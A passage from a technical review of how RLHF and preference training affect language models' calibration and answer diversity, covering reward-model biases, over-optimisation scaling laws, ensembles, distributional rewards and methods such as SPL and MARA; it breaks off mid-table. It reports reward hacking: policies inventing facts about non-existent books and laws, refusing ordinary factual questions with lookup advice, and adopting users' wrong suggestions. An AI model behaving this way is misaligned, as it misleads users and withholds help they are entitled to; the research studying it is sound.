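A reward model that favours confident language could explain this. Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from a benchmark for reward models and made two copies of each answer, adding a random confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the benchmark marked the answer as worse. A model trained with DPO showed the same pattern in its implied rewards.

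Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the reward models were rating text unlike most of their training data. A test with ordinary phrases is closer to normal use. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the rewards that OpenAssistant's reward model gave to statements with different wording, and how often people relied on similar statements.

| Wording | Reward score | How often people relied on it |
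|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthened, such as "I'm certain" | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged, such as "I think" | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scored hedged statements 5.9 lower than plain ones, which corresponds to a 99.7% chance of preferring the plain statement. It also scored strengthened statements lower than plain ones, so it penalised hedging without favouring the most emphatic wording. Plain statements may still affect users much as strengthened ones do, since users relied on them nearly as often. The tested models themselves still favoured strengthened over hedged wording when the sampling temperature was raised, which suggests that correcting wording requires a different method from correcting token probabilities.

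A reward model's bias toward confident text is a plausible extra cause of overconfidence in RLHF, but overconfidence can grow without it. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, no reward model judged the wording, yet token confidence still rose. Stated confidence probably rose too, from about 90% to 95%, if we again estimate it by adding the ECE to the accuracy.

### Does grading reward guessing?

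Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way developers grade answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, so the best strategy is never to abstain. The researchers reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models that score confident detail above accuracy.

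Penalizing wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

This explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It explains less about the calibration results above, because most of those tests required an answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model is 55% or 99% sure, so no particular level of confidence is rewarded. Xie and colleagues used much the same right-or-wrong information for all three methods, yet obtained an ECE of 0.034 with SFT and 0.135 with GRPO. Calibration therefore depends on how the training method uses the labels, as the sharpening explanation predicts.

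### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair corrects the model's probabilities without changing the model. Developers fit a temperature using questions with known answers. This doesn't change which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same if the model always gives its top answer. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this use of temperature from the more familiar one of making generated text more varied. A developer can read confidence at a temperature of 2.5 and still generate text at a lower one.

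More flexible corrections have more parameters. Vector scaling gives each option its own multiplier and offset, while matrix scaling lets every option's score affect every other. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) notes that a full matrix is impractical for a language model's whole vocabulary, but it works for four options. Sahoo applied matrix scaling to the model trained for sycophancy and reduced its ECE from 0.107 to 0.042. Accuracy rose by 3 points, because matrix scaling can change which option scores highest. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes adjusting the model and the calibration parameters together, using one objective to discourage overconfidence and another to preserve task performance.

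Users who can't see token probabilities can instead change the prompt to improve calibration. In MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model for its confidence reduced the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. This method doesn't change the answer and requires only one more query.

In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, SFT after reinforcement learning improved calibration the most and also raised average accuracy. The effect on GSM8K accuracy depended on the source of the training examples. Training on the original GSM8K solutions reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by 1.7 points.

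The repaired confidence was also more useful for deciding when to search for documents. In one test, the model searched only when its confidence was below a threshold. Before SFT, it was rarely moderately confident, so it searched on 25% to 31% of questions at any threshold from 10% to 90%. After SFT, changing the threshold changed how often it searched, and searching on 58% of questions gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy.

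Other researchers change the reward. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones (PPO-M). Their alternative, PPO-C, keeps the reward model and adjusts its score. An answer that scores above the recent average earns more if the model states high confidence, and one that scores below average earns more if the model states low confidence. RLCR, an earlier method that Ma and colleagues tested, adds a Brier penalty to the correctness reward. Their own method, DCPO, has the model write its confidence after its answer and trains the two parts with separate rewards.

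| Repair | Tested on | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT after RL | Seven benchmarks | 0.163 → 0.034 | 78.2% → 82.0% |
| PPO-M instead of PPO | CommonsenseQA | 0.173 → 0.121 | 76.4% → 77.1% |
| PPO-C instead of PPO | CommonsenseQA | 0.173 → 0.046 | 76.4% → 77.0% |
| RLCR instead of GRPO | Five mathematics tests | 0.372 → 0.139 | 57.4% → 56.5% |
| DCPO instead of GRPO | Five mathematics tests | 0.372 → 0.128 | 57.4% → 60.8% |

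Accuracy fell more on some benchmarks than the averages show. RLCR reduced it from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024 and from 32.0% to 26.7% on a set of programming problems. PPO-C reduced it from 50.5% to 48.0% on professional knowledge. The GRPO figure in the table is for a model that had to state its confidence. Without that requirement, GRPO reached 60.4%, so DCPO roughly matches the accuracy of ordinary training rather than improving on it.

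Ma and colleagues argue that a reward combining accuracy and calibration must sacrifice accuracy. In an overconfident model whose confident answers are more often right, reducing confidence also makes the right answers less likely. But their proof treats accuracy as fixed when deriving how to reduce calibration error. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the two aims don't always conflict. Their experiments support separate rewards more directly. When they removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

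The form of the confidence reward also affects calibration. PPO-C's adjustment is proportional to the stated confidence, so if an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, the model maximises its reward by stating 100%. A model that fully maximised this reward would state only 0% or 100%, and the good results above may depend on stopping training before that point. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. DCPO uses the absolute error, which has the same problem as PPO-C's reward if the target is whether a single answer is right. DCPO reduces the problem by basing the target partly on the share of eight sampled answers that are right, so a moderate confidence can receive the highest reward on a problem the model solves half the time.

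## Experiments with reward models that report uncertainty or disagreement

A standard reward model gives no estimate of the error in its scores, and optimisation makes this harmful. Suppose a developer samples 100 answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores half of them exactly. The other half are unlike its training data, and their scores contain a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest score nearly always belongs to one of these inaccurately scored answers. On average, that score is about 5.0 above the mean, but the answer's true quality is only about 1.0 above it. The best of the 50 accurately scored answers would average about 2.2 above the mean.

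A policy trained on single-value reward scores moves towards the answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Two kinds of remedy add an estimate to the score, either of the uncertainty that comes from limited data or of how much people disagree.

### How far score and quality diverge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of reward model overoptimisation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold model's score.

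The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation.

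The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4.

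These labels always marked the answer that the gold model scored higher, so they contained no disagreement. The curves therefore measure only errors from limited data and small proxies.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) reports a milder pattern in policies with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained at $\beta=0.005$, with two larger public reward models as the gold standard. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run at $\beta=0.001$, the gold score fell 0.07 standard deviations from its peak.

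The policies learned different habits depending on the reward model. Neither proxy reward model distinguished true answers from false ones. The one built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on its scores invented facts for 97% to 100% of the non-existent books, laws and companies in a test. The one built on Llama gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Training on its scores raised the share of ordinary factual questions that a Llama policy left unanswered from 21% to 98%. The policy typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

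Over-optimisation can narrow a model's answers even when raters agree, if the reward model overrates one kind of answer. A model that answers nearly every factual question with search advice, for example, is repetitive as well as unhelpful. Wang and colleagues saw a possible sign of this narrowing in three public model series, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The share of answers with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points between SFT and DPO, then stayed flat in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards. Formatting was also the largest single source of unearned reward they identified when a Qwen policy trained on the Qwen proxy's scores.

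### Why more comparisons help slowly

More data makes the scores more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in their model the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ the limit on the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $n$ independent, normally distributed values is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above average, so even perfect use of the comparisons can't yield a better answer.

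Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 1.4. In experiments over this range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted shape ($R^2=0.992$ for the smallest proxy). A plain logarithm fitted the results for that proxy almost as well (0.990), but a straight line did not (0.571). The theorem also implies that developers should increase how far they let the policy move only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. It assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which is unrealistic because a real reward model learns about new answers from similar ones.

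Giving a reward model richer feedback may help more than giving it more feedback. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), one proxy reward model learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. New feedback corrected it between rounds, but reinforcement learning still over-optimised it within 200 steps in every round. A proxy that learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust.

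### Ensembles and cautious scores

Researchers usually estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table below uses invented scores. Its last column subtracts 0.5 times the variance, the multiple that worked best in their main test of best-of-$n$ sampling.

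| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Strange | 5, 4, 4, 3, −1 | 3.0 | −1 | 0.80 |

The mean favours the strange answer, while the two cautious rules favour the familiar one.

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even at 12,500 samples per prompt, while averaging the ensemble's scores led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

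With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty ($\beta=0.01$). A single reward model needed a penalty of $\beta=0.2$ to prevent it, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

The weaker penalty that an ensemble permits is good for quality but may reduce variety. If the scores reflect a 60–40 vote between two answers and the reference model gives both equally often, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 88% of the time at $\beta=0.2$ and practically always at $\beta=0.01$. An ensemble could therefore protect a policy from the reward model's errors while allowing it to drop more of the minority's answers. Coste and colleagues judged their policies by gold score and win rate, neither of which measures variety.

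Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula. They treat the reward as a random quantity and replace it with

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This quantity approaches the mean for large $\beta$ and the lowest possible value for small $\beta$. If the reward is normally distributed, the quantity equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend this formula as the default for small ensembles.

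This default can fail at the usual settings. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives the strange answer in the table a score of $3-4.4/0.2=-19$, although no model scored it below −1 and the full formula gives −0.84. The researchers point out this problem and note that the weight on uncertainty need not equal the weight on the KL penalty. Their paper contains a derivation but no experiments, so it doesn't show which weight works best.

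Running several large reward models during training takes a lot of computation, so other recent work looks for ways to estimate uncertainty with less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network and obtains gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes further variants, including ensembles of small add-on modules and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a measure of each answer's unfamiliarity from its reward before choosing the best of $N$ samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model to predict a range of scores and uses the range's width to stabilise GRPO. All of these methods aim to make the reward more reliable rather than to make answers more varied.

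### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the benefit of ensembles through the difference between proxy and gold rewards. In a simple version, each model's error has a shared part with variance $c$ and a separate part with variance $v$, so the average of $n$ models has error variance $c+v/n$. Adding models never reduces $c$. The five models of Coste and colleagues came from the same pretrained network, and output layers on a single network share even more.

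Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, tested how much reward models disagree when they differ only in their random seeds. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models for each task, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

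Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-$n$ tests on Reddit summaries with the largest proxies, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the SFT model's 85.3% of the time with a single proxy, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. Averaging the members' scores usually worked at least as well as the cautious rules, unlike in the noisy-label tests of Coste and colleagues.

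Even the better ensembles failed when all their members rewarded the same feature. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After RLHF with the ensemble, about 50% of answers did. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training data but underestimate it far from that data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

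The lists are the closest these experiments come to measuring variety. Answers drifted towards this one format, and using an ensemble did not prevent it. This result doesn't show whether repeated answers to the same prompt became more alike.

Using different model families may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues' Qwen and Llama proxies gave about the same score to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion and answers that did not, while the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for answers that adopted it. An ensemble of the two proxies would show no disagreement here. The proxies did differ on invented details, so an ensemble could have flagged many of those.

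*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to the reference model during preference training on fixed data can increase reward hacking in later reinforcement learning, although many expect it to be safer. The paper attributes the increase to answers outside the reward model's training data.

### A distribution of scores for each answer

With unlimited data, all the reward models in an ensemble would learn the same score gap for a question that splits raters 80–20, even though the raters still disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning* to represent this disagreement between people.

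Their first version gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. If raters chose answer $a$ over answer $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $t$. This is the negative logarithm of the chance that a random draw from $a$'s distribution exceeds one from $b$'s. The second version gives each answer a histogram over evenly spaced values. Its loss uses the same chance, with ties counting half:

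$$-\log\sum_{i,j}P_a(i)\,P_b(j)\,w_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}=1,\ \tfrac12\ \text{or}\ 0\ \text{for}\ i>j,\ i=j,\ i<j.$$

A histogram can record splits that single scores can't. In the earlier example with splits of 60%, 60% and 90%, let $a$ have the value 4 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, $b$ the value 3 with probability 90% and 1 otherwise, and $c$ always the value 2. These histograms reproduce all three splits exactly, which no choice of means and standard deviations can do.

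The histograms still don't show how much people care. Their averages are 2.4 for $a$, 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, so $b$ again ranks first, even though $a$ had the highest average value in the original example. The loss depends only on the order of the values, so the data fit equally well whether $a$'s upper value is 4 or 10.

Both versions also draw the two scores independently, which can misrepresent people's preferences. Suppose a joke sharply divides an audience, but everyone thinks a second wording is slightly better than the first. The two wordings then have wide score distributions with nearly equal means, so independent draws predict an almost even vote, even though everyone would vote for the second wording.

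Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets doesn't receive the raters' instruction, which is therefore hidden context. To measure its effect, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers' mean scores rather than the spread of scores for each answer. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For histograms it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, with the lowest share on the combined data, but their values for the same data differ so much that shares are comparable only within a version.

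The researchers then used the spread to make the reward model's scores more conservative. The conservative variants scored each response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, the value that a draw falls below only 1% of the time. To test the reward model, the researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with a safe and a harmful response, and counted how often the model scored the harmful one higher.

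| Reward model, trained on both sets | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Histogram | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Histogram, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The whole improvement came from using the low quantile, since without it both distributional models did worse than the standard one. A harmful response can score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, which gives it a wide distribution of scores and a poor score at the low quantile.

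This experiment tested only reward models and did not train a language model on their scores, so it can't show whether the scores affect the variety of answers. Using the low quantile might well reduce variety, because it penalises every answer that some people strongly dislike. In the grant example, mentioning the Pell Grant has a value of −1 for most students, so its low quantile is −1, while silence has a value of 0 for everyone. A cautious policy would stay silent, however much the other students would gain from the mention. A developer who wanted variety could use the spread of scores in other ways, such as finding prompts on which the assistant should offer several answers or ask a question first.

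*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model assign probabilities to a fixed scale of ratings, then trains it with much the same loss as the histogram version. A second step uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to move the probabilities into the matching part of the scale. These labels add some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons leave out, such as whether both answers in a pair are good.

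The version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models in the comparison. The quality labels changed the average by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. These figures measure how well the method picks preferred answers. According to the paper, a distribution with several peaks can also represent disagreement between raters, but benchmarks that mark one answer as correct can't confirm this.

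### Several reward functions

Another approach, MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024), infers groups of raters from their choices and learns a separate reward function for each group. It then trains one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

This can produce variety on a single prompt. If answer A is worth 1 to one group and 0 to another, and B is the reverse, then without a KL penalty the best policy gives each answer half the time. The split is the same whether the groups make up 80% and 20% of people or 99% and 1%, so it protects minorities but doesn't reflect the groups' sizes.

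The result also depends on the zero point of each group's scores, which comparisons don't determine. In the grant example, if not mentioning the grant scores 0 for both groups, the majority is worse off whenever the assistant mentions it, so the policy never mentions it. If each group's two scores average 0 instead, the policy mentions the grant half the time. Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well their policies served each group, which doesn't measure how varied the answers were.

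Halpern and colleagues proposed pairwise calibrated rewards in 2025, a method that doesn't require dividing raters into groups. It trains a collection of reward functions so that, for every pair of answers, the share of functions that score the first answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. Developers can then train a separate policy on each function, and the system can pick one of these policies at random for each request.

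In theory this avoids amplifying majorities. If eight of ten functions score A above B, a very small $\beta$ makes each of the ten policies almost always give the answer its own function scores higher, but the system as a whole still gives A 80% of the time. Three functions are also enough to reproduce the three-way cycle that no single set of scores can fit.

But with more than two answers, matching every pair doesn't determine how often each answer should appear. Suppose every pair among A, B and C splits evenly. Half the functions could rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so no policy gives B. If the functions cover all six orders equally, B appears a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues measured how closely the functions' votes matched the raters', so their evidence, too, is about the rewards rather than the answers.

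Random choice can also give a user the answer that someone else wanted, as in the grant example. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate the benefit of information about users with two equally common types of user, each of which values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the two answers has an average value of one half, while a policy that can tell the types apart achieves 1. That policy still gives both answers equally often across the population, but a user who repeats the question gets the same answer every time.

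## Experiments with changed objectives, data and sampling

Besides improving the reward model, researchers have changed how a model samples its answers, what the objective maximises and which answers the training data favour. Each change tests a suspected cause of the loss of diversity or calibration. For example, if diversity returns when only the weight of the entropy term changes, that weight was at least part of the cause.

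### Why a higher temperature loses fluency first

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs no training. A temperature $t$ above 1 raises each next-token probability to the power $1/t$, which flattens the distribution, so it might seem to undo the sharpening that a small $\beta$ causes.

In a hypothetical example of the difficulty, a model is writing a 100-token story about a doctor. It names the doctor Amelia 99.9% of the time and uses each of ten other names 0.01% of the time. At every other step, ten sensible tokens share 99.99% of the probability equally, and 50,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.01%.

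| Temperature | Chance of a different name | Chance of at least one nonsensical token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 17% |
| 1.4 | 1.4% | 79% |

Raising the temperature makes both the other names and the nonsensical tokens more frequent, and it increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. A nonsensical token can also appear at any step, whereas the name is chosen only once. By the time one story in seventy gives the doctor a different name, most stories contain an error. Real models behave similarly. For example, text-davinci-002 produced nonsense before its answers became varied.

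Filters can remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Slocum and colleagues tested three of them on a model trained with DPO. Top-k kept the 180 most likely tokens, top-p kept the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of 90%, and min-p kept tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. The model's output stayed readable up to temperatures of about 2.5 with top-k, 1.7 with top-p and 4 with min-p, compared with about 1.5 without a filter. But a filter can't restore an option that training has made very rare. In the example, top-p and min-p would both remove the ten other names along with the nonsense.

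### Matching the reward model's preferences

Another remedy, drawn from the proofs about the objective, is the entropy bonus that gives exact preference matching. Used alone, this bonus would also reward nonsense, so Xiao and colleagues apply it only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and use the standard KL penalty elsewhere. With a threshold of 1, the KL penalty applies everywhere, as in ordinary RLHF.

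To measure the result, they sampled two answers to each prompt and compared the policy's relative probability of the two with the preference the reward model predicts. The divergence in the table is the average KL divergence between these, so zero means a perfect match. All figures are for Llama-2-7B at $\beta=1$.

| Training | Divergence | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
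| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The new objective reduced the divergence by up to 29%, and by 41% on the smaller OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). However, answers more than doubled in length, and entropy fell even though the method rewards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy may concentrate on text above the threshold.

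The entropy figures are hard to interpret. They appear to be averages per token, since the total entropy of a 100-token answer would normally be much higher. If so, the total entropy of an answer rose, mainly because the answers were longer. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the policy's own tokens are, normally rises and falls with entropy, but here it moved in the opposite direction. A few very erratic answers among many predictable ones could produce this pattern.

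This experiment therefore supports the claim that the objective affects how well a policy matches its reward model. It doesn't show that users would see more varied answers. The reward model's preferences may also differ from people's, and the divergence doesn't measure that difference.

### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method of Slocum and colleagues, keeps the reference model but gives entropy a weight of its own. The objective is

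$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives standard RLHF. Otherwise, the optimal policy is the standard one with the probability of every answer raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ works like a temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens, so Slocum and colleagues call it the global temperature. They also derive a version of the DPO loss with the two weights and use it in their experiments.

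When $\beta=0.1$, the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of people prefer one of them, the trained model gives the majority's answer a probability of 99.9999% at a global temperature of 1, 99.9% at 2, 94% at 5 and 80% at 10. Fully matching people's preferences therefore requires raising the global temperature from 1 to 10. Slocum and colleagues found that a smaller increase worked best in practice, because quality fell as the global temperature rose.

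In their chat experiment, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. In all nine pairings, SPL gave more variety at a given quality, or more quality at a given variety, than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of the nine, it also beat every filter. Even at a global temperature of 11, most of its answers still made sense.

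The training data is a likelier explanation for this last result than the optimum. SPL learns from pairs of mostly fluent answers, so it mainly changes how the policy divides probability between them, while a sampling temperature flattens the whole distribution. The optimum alone doesn't explain the result because, if each token were independent of the ones before it, raising a whole answer's probability to a power would have exactly the same effect as raising each token's.

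The sample stories suggest that SPL restores only limited variety. DPO produced two stories about Dr. Amelia and her father, while SPL at a global temperature of 2 produced one about a Dr. Alanna and her mother and another about a Dr. Emma Hughes and her younger sister. Both SPL stories are still about a woman doctor beside a seriously ill relative in a hospital, and the second also mentions an unexplained "Brenden". Two stories are weak evidence, but they illustrate how names and relationships can vary while the plot stays the same, which a count of different names would not show.

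### Difficult problems and calibration

Slocum and colleagues also used SPL to test directly whether lost variety makes difficult problems harder to solve. They trained a Mistral-7B model on general preference data and sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH benchmark. They counted a problem as solved if any of the samples was right.

On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL did 10% better than DPO with all 128 samples, and 4% better than DPO with a raised temperature. It matched DPO's 128-sample result with only 84 samples. But standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. More varied models also did worse when they had only one attempt, because they assigned less probability to the approach most likely to work. The gain therefore depends on having many attempts and a way to recognise the right one.

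The calibration results are clearer evidence about the cause. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO made the probabilities of the four answer options less accurate than after SFT. Raising the global temperature during training reversed this, and SPL soon had a lower calibration error than the SFT model. Accuracy stayed about the same and was higher than DPO's at global temperatures slightly above 1. Since the compared models differed only in the entropy weight, this supports the view that the objective's sharpening harms calibration.

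The result doesn't show that SPL is the best fix. For a one-letter answer, a global temperature is the same as an ordinary one, so fitting a temperature after DPO should in theory help about as much, without new training. The experiment also measured only token probabilities, so SPL's effect on a model's stated confidence is unknown. The recipe that Slocum and colleagues followed for these two tests used preference labels from GPT-4, so human disagreement played no part.

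### Raising the reward of rare answers

More entropy doesn't specifically help a good answer that was rare to begin with. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, does so by changing the reward. In each batch of samples, it takes the answers whose reward is above a threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor $z$. Every other good answer $y$ then receives the reward

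$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The bonus exactly offsets the anchor's higher probability under the reference model, so the optimal policy gives all the good answers the same probability. In the earlier example, where the reference model gives two correct solutions 15% and 1% of the time, the rare one gets an extra reward of $0.1\ln15\approx0.27$ at $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy then gives each solution about half the time, instead of keeping the common one 15 times as likely.

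When Qwen2.5-3B had to choose 1 or 2 at random, many of the MARA runs ended close to an even split, unlike the standard runs. The MARA runs also followed the required format about as well as the standard runs. The task is a fair test of the supposed cause because both numbers are equally good and the right distribution is known.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested chat, a harder case. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a learned reward model, then scored the trained model with a different reward model. The table compares the original model, the model after standard training with RLOO (a simple reinforcement learning algorithm), and the model after training with MARA. "Reverse" and "forward" refer to the direction of the KL penalty.

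| Qwen3-1.7B | Separate reward score | Distinct n-grams | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GX-Chen and colleagues summarize MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. The reward scores support the claim about quality, but the evidence for diversity is mixed. Each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the reverse version's lead over RLOO could be due to chance, though the forward version's lead is more convincing. Embedding diversity stayed below the original model's under every method. Standard training had also barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse for MARA to repair in this experiment.

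Another weakness of MARA for open-ended requests is that it equalises the probability of texts rather than ideas, so an idea that the model can phrase in many ways gets more probability in total. MARA also rewards length. If 20 extra tokens make an answer a million times less likely under the reference model, its reward rises by about 1.4 points at $\beta=0.1$. Above the threshold, MARA ignores differences in quality, so the result depends heavily on the developer's choice of threshold.

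### Dividing the reward by how often an answer appears

Sinha and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the training update, which reinforces common answers more than equally good rare ones. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its share of the current group of samples. Suppose 12 of 16 samples give solution A and 4 give solution B, and both are correct, with a reward of 1. Each A then gets $1/0.75\approx1.33$ and each B gets $1/0.25=4$. The group's average is 2, so training makes B more likely and A less likely. Training stabilizes when each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward.

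They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, all of them listed. The table gives the share of these solutions that the trained language model found.

| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
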